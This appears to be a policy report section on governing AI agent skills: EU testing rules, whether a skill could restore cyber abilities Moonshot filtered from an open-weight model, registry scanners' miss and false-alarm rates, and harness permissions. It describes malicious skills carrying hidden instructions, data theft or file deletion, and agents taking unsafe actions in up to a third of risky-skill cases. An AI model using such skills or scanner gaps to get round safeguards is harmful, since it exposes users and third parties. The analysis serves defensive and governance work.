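The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI bears on the first assumption. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test advanced models. The code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

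Appendix 3.2 of the code covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the appendix as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods and to match both the resources of likely misusers and the model's expected use. The examples include scaffolding (another word for the harness), tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Skills are not among the examples, but a skill is essentially a prompt with scripts attached. A developer that tested only a bare model would have trouble arguing that it had followed the appendix.

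Careful testing of this kind would capture some of what later skills add, but it could miss specialist knowledge that the testers don't have. For example, testers who didn't know the standard method for SkillsBench's flood task would have concluded that agents could hardly do it.

Tests also go out of date. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes model evaluations as integral to the whole life of a model. The law firm BCLP explains that signatories must repeat their risk assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to doubt their safety framework. Registries change faster. ClawHub grew from 26,629 skills in March 2026 to about 67,500 at the end of May.

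The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the small number of providers whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk. The chapter covers models and not the systems built on them, so it places no duties on a company that only runs a registry or makes a harness.

Tse and colleagues want developers to retest a model after any material change in its tool use or agent abilities. That covers changes the developer makes, such as adding a browser. It is less clear whether it covers a popular skill written by someone else, although such a skill could affect the model just as much.

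The timing of a test matters more for open-weight models. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous with a new skill, its provider can add a filter the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can only warn people and be more careful with the next release. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend stricter limits for open weights, and tests of what a skilled user could get out of a modified model. They also recommend releasing in stages. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely through its own service, and published the weights last. Until then, a test of the model with skills could still have changed the decision to publish them.

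China may regulate some of the procedures themselves. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express. A skill for finding vulnerabilities might count as such a tool, but the proposal was still a draft open for comment.

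### Could a skill restore what a developer removed?

Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful to attackers by removing cyber-related material from two phases of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One phase used written text, and the other used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot kept the general programming material.

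K3.1 Pro, the filtered model, scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often (19.0% against 9.5%), but it still scored higher than the model it replaced.

Tse and colleagues point out that filtering training data limits what a model knows, but doesn't stop it from using dangerous information that somebody supplies while it is working. They mean documents the model looks up and tools it calls. A skill supplies information in much the same way.

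Whether a skill could restore what Moonshot removed is untested. The result would be easy to express:

share restored = (filtered model with skill − filtered model without skill) ÷ (unfiltered model without skill − filtered model without skill)

If a skill raised K3.1 Pro's score from 81.0% to 86.0%, it would have restored 5.0 of the 9.5 missing points, or 53%. The testers would also need to give the skill to the unfiltered version, because if that version gained five points too, the skill would be useful to any model and the gap would remain. Moonshot could run this comparison, but outsiders have only the filtered model.

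There is reason to expect at least a partial effect, because K3.1 Pro programs well but lacks some specialist material. Elsewhere, skills have helped capable models with knowledge gaps the most. However, written steps are unlikely to make up for a missing ability, and the reinforcement learning tasks may have built such an ability.

A determined user could instead train the open-weight model on the missing material. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models that had never seen hazardous content resisted such retraining far better than models that developers had patched after training. Retraining also takes expertise and computing power. If a skill did work, it would be a much easier way around the filter, open to people who couldn't retrain a model.

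### The case for shared, readable procedures

People can read a skill, which makes it easier to govern than a model in one important respect. Li (2026) points out in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, that skills written as text can move between models and still be inspected and edited. If users didn't share skills, many would type similar instructions into private chats, where no outsider could review them.

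A common format also lets registries use the same security scanners. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, checks skills for both ClawHub and another registry, SkillMD. One of the most accurate scanners, skill-vetter, is itself a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review, so it can spread by the same routes as the skills it checks.

Shared rules look feasible too. Jiang and colleagues compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies and matched every prohibition in one to at least one category in the other. Two companies are a small sample, but the overlap gives a registry a reasonable starting point for a single standard covering all its skills.

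Defenders can use portable procedures too, not only attackers. A hospital or a small company could run a security skill with an open-weight model on its own machines, without sending details of its weaknesses to an AI provider. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations check older software that gets little attention.

Jiang and colleagues used a model to score 98,440 skills from ClawHub and Skills.Rest and classified 4.93% as harmful, meaning that their intended use breaks the usage policies. About a third of those (1,683) were in areas such as medicine and finance, where the policies allow AI advice if a professional reviews it and the user knows that AI was involved. One calculates the risk of death for intensive-care patients. It is competently written and cites the medical literature, but counts as harmful because it has no step for a clinician's review.

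That leaves 3.2% for prohibited uses such as cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy. The true share could be lower. The model was given only each skill's name, description and section headings, and about a quarter of the skills it flagged in a hand-checked sample were false alarms.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. The same test is useful for skills. A procedure from a standard security textbook adds little if capable models already know it. One that contains an expert's unpublished method could add much more, though a registry might list both under the same heading.

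Harmful skills were a small share of ClawHub's large collection, but users were still finding them. These skills had a median of 261 downloads, compared with 229 for the others. The download counts don't show what users did with the skills.

### What registry screening catches

Jiang and colleagues distinguish malicious skills from harmful ones. A malicious skill attacks its own user, for example by stealing passwords. A harmful skill does what it promises but harms someone other than its user. Registry scanners are designed mainly to catch malicious skills. Jiang and colleagues note that these scanners look for malware and hidden instructions but don't check whether a skill's stated purpose breaks a usage policy.

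The evidence on scanners is therefore mostly about protecting users. It is still relevant to the case for shared screening, because a registry that can't reliably recognise an attack on its users will probably have more trouble judging what those users intend.

**ClawHub's three scanners.** *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus engines, a second tool searches for risky patterns in text and code, and SkillSpector examines what the instructions would have an agent do. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

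The three scanners look for different things, so their disagreement doesn't mean that two of them were usually wrong. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry finally judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills that the registry judged only suspicious. The registry's verdicts came from a language model that was given the scanners' reports, so they can't establish which scanner was right. Koc and colleagues, who work for the foundation behind ClawHub and for NVIDIA, conclude that a registry should combine several kinds of evidence.

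*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on skills already labelled malicious or safe. Cisco's skill-scanner, the most accurate of those that registries use, missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of safe ones. The community's skill-vetter missed more malicious skills (7.0%) but flagged fewer safe ones (6.3%).

Those error rates are a problem when malicious skills are rare. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 150,108 skills from seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious, or about 270 in every 100,000. The table applies the two scanners' error rates to a registry with that share of malicious skills.

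| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Malicious skills missed | Safe skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 257 | 13 | About 17,750 |
| skill-vetter | 251 | 19 | About 6,280 |

Only about one in 70 warnings from skill-scanner would be correct, and one in 26 from skill-vetter. Real registries may produce fewer false alarms, because test collections can contain more difficult cases. The MALSKILLS detector wrongly flagged 5% of the safe skills in its benchmark but only about 0.15% of those in the seven registries. But Yang and colleagues found that another scanner, SkillSpector, advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills it had checked. Users who see warnings on nearly half of all skills will probably learn to ignore them.

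Many false alarms occur because scanners flag skills that read passwords or run commands without checking whether the skill's job requires it. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) scored 138,133 public skills with fixed rules. They rated 82.4% safe and flagged 1.75%, but when they inspected the highest-scoring skills, most were legitimate security tools such as antivirus scanners. Blocking every procedure that looks dangerous would therefore take useful tools away from defenders.

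Fixed rules also miss attacks that look ordinary. In tests with artificial malicious skills, the SkillsMetric rules caught 93% of those that sent data to an outsider but none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files, because normal clean-up scripts also delete files. The scan of public skills covered only SKILL.md files, not the scripts, where malicious code is more likely to be, so the overall share of risky skills is probably higher than 1.75%.

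Screening has not kept malicious skills out of registries. Wang and colleagues confirmed 400 malicious skills, 262 of them in three registries that claim to screen their skills. The registries had not yet responded to the reports when the study appeared. Yang and colleagues found no scanner at two other registries, SkillsMP and Skills.Rest, although Jiang and colleagues report that Skills.Rest says it scans and reviews submissions.

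*SkillSentry* (2026) uses a better method, which runs each skill in a simulated environment and monitors what it does. On one benchmark it caught 96.1% of harmful skills and rarely rejected a safe one. Cisco's scanner, when used with a language model, caught about as many harmful skills (97.0%) but wrongly flagged 53.7% of the safe ones. That is far more than in the test by Yang and colleagues, so the scanner's false alarm rate depends heavily on which safe skills it is tested on. SkillSentry's results come from its own developers, and running every skill takes more computation than reading it.

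Some scanners also improve with simple changes. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to correct the mistakes they had found, and its accuracy rose in eight of nine settings.

### What each remedy could reach

Several of the remedies would protect users from malicious skills, but few would do much to stop a user who wants a harmful one.

| Remedy | What it could reach | What it would miss | Effect on a user who intends harm |
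|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned references in place of copies | Projects that load a skill from its source | Copies people made by hand | Very small |
| Signed origin | Anyone who checks who published a skill and whether it has changed | Unsafe skills from genuine publishers | Small, though it may deter some publishers |
| Registry review | Skills listed in that registry | Private files and other sites | Moderate, if reviewers check a skill's purpose |
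| Permissions in the harness | Every skill the harness runs | Harnesses whose owner removes the limits | Large only where someone else controls the harness |
| Testing models with popular skills | Release decisions and providers' filters | Private skills and later ones | Large for hosted models, but for open weights only before release |

A project could store a versioned reference to a skill, which gives its address and version number, instead of a copy. If the author fixed a flaw, every project that followed the address could get the new version, whereas only about a fifth of today's copies pick up later edits. A registry could also withdraw a dangerous skill in one place. But with automatic updates, an attacker who took over the source could reach every project at once. Keeping a project on one version prevents that but delays security fixes, so someone would still need to review updates.

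A digital signature shows that a skill comes from a particular publisher and hasn't been altered since it was signed. NVIDIA scans and reviews its verified skills before signing them, and publishes each with a card that documents it. When Koc and colleagues studied ClawHub, it had proposed signing but not introduced it. A signature would expose a tampered copy of a well-known skill, but it doesn't show whether the original is safe. A harness that doesn't check signatures would also load an unsigned copy as usual.

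Jiang and colleagues want registries to check what a skill is for as well as whether it contains malware, and to verify publishers' identities in the most sensitive areas. Registries removed some harmful skills after the researchers reported them. Removal makes a skill harder to find but doesn't affect copies people already have. In Seddik's simulation, auditing 100 well-chosen, influential repositories prevented only about 15% of later high-risk adoptions.

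**Permissions in the harness.** A harness can require approval before an agent spends money, deletes files or sends data elsewhere, whichever skill it is running, including private skills that no registry has scanned. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) shows why clean scans aren't enough. Of 29,257 skills that passed all of ClawHub's checks, 705 contained instructions to do something that many organisations forbid without supervision. One publisher accounted for 506 of these by repeating a single installation instruction, and the other 199 came from 134 other publishers. These instructions don't imply bad intent, since an action can be fine on a hobbyist's laptop and forbidden at a bank. Only the harness can apply the bank's rule.

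Agents are not careful enough to do without such limits. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models harmless tasks along with 263 risky skills from public marketplaces. Even the safest combinations of model and harness took an unsafe action in about 17% of cases. For the two models tested in both Codex and Claude Code, changing the harness changed the rate by only two to three percentage points. Within Claude Code, the rate ranged from 17% to 32% depending on the model. In Codex, the open-weight GLM 5.1 had a rate of 19%, about the same as GPT-5.4, so moving to an open-weight model doesn't always make a user less safe.

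The Agent Plugins standard leaves permissions to each product, so a skill that needs approval in one harness may run without it in another. An employer can control this for its own staff by choosing the harness and its settings. But someone who runs an open-source harness at home can remove any of its limits, so permissions protect well against malicious skills but poorly against deliberate misuse.

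A developer could run its safety tests with and without popular skills. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) describes a suitable method. Like SkillsBench, it compares results with and without a skill, but it leaves any other skills the agent needs in place. The method is meant for skill authors checking their own work, but a safety team could use it to find out which skills push a model past a limit.

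The number of runs looks manageable. Fifty skills with ten tasks each, two conditions and three attempts would take 50 × 10 × 2 × 3 = 3,000 runs, about a third of the number in SkillsBench. Choosing the skills would be harder. Choosing by installation count would mostly select ordinary office and programming procedures, so testers would also need specialist skills in the areas that worry them, including some that they commission from experts. A hosted provider could repeat the tests every few months as new skills appeared. The developer of an open-weight model would need to finish them before publishing the weights, and leave some margin for skills nobody had written yet.
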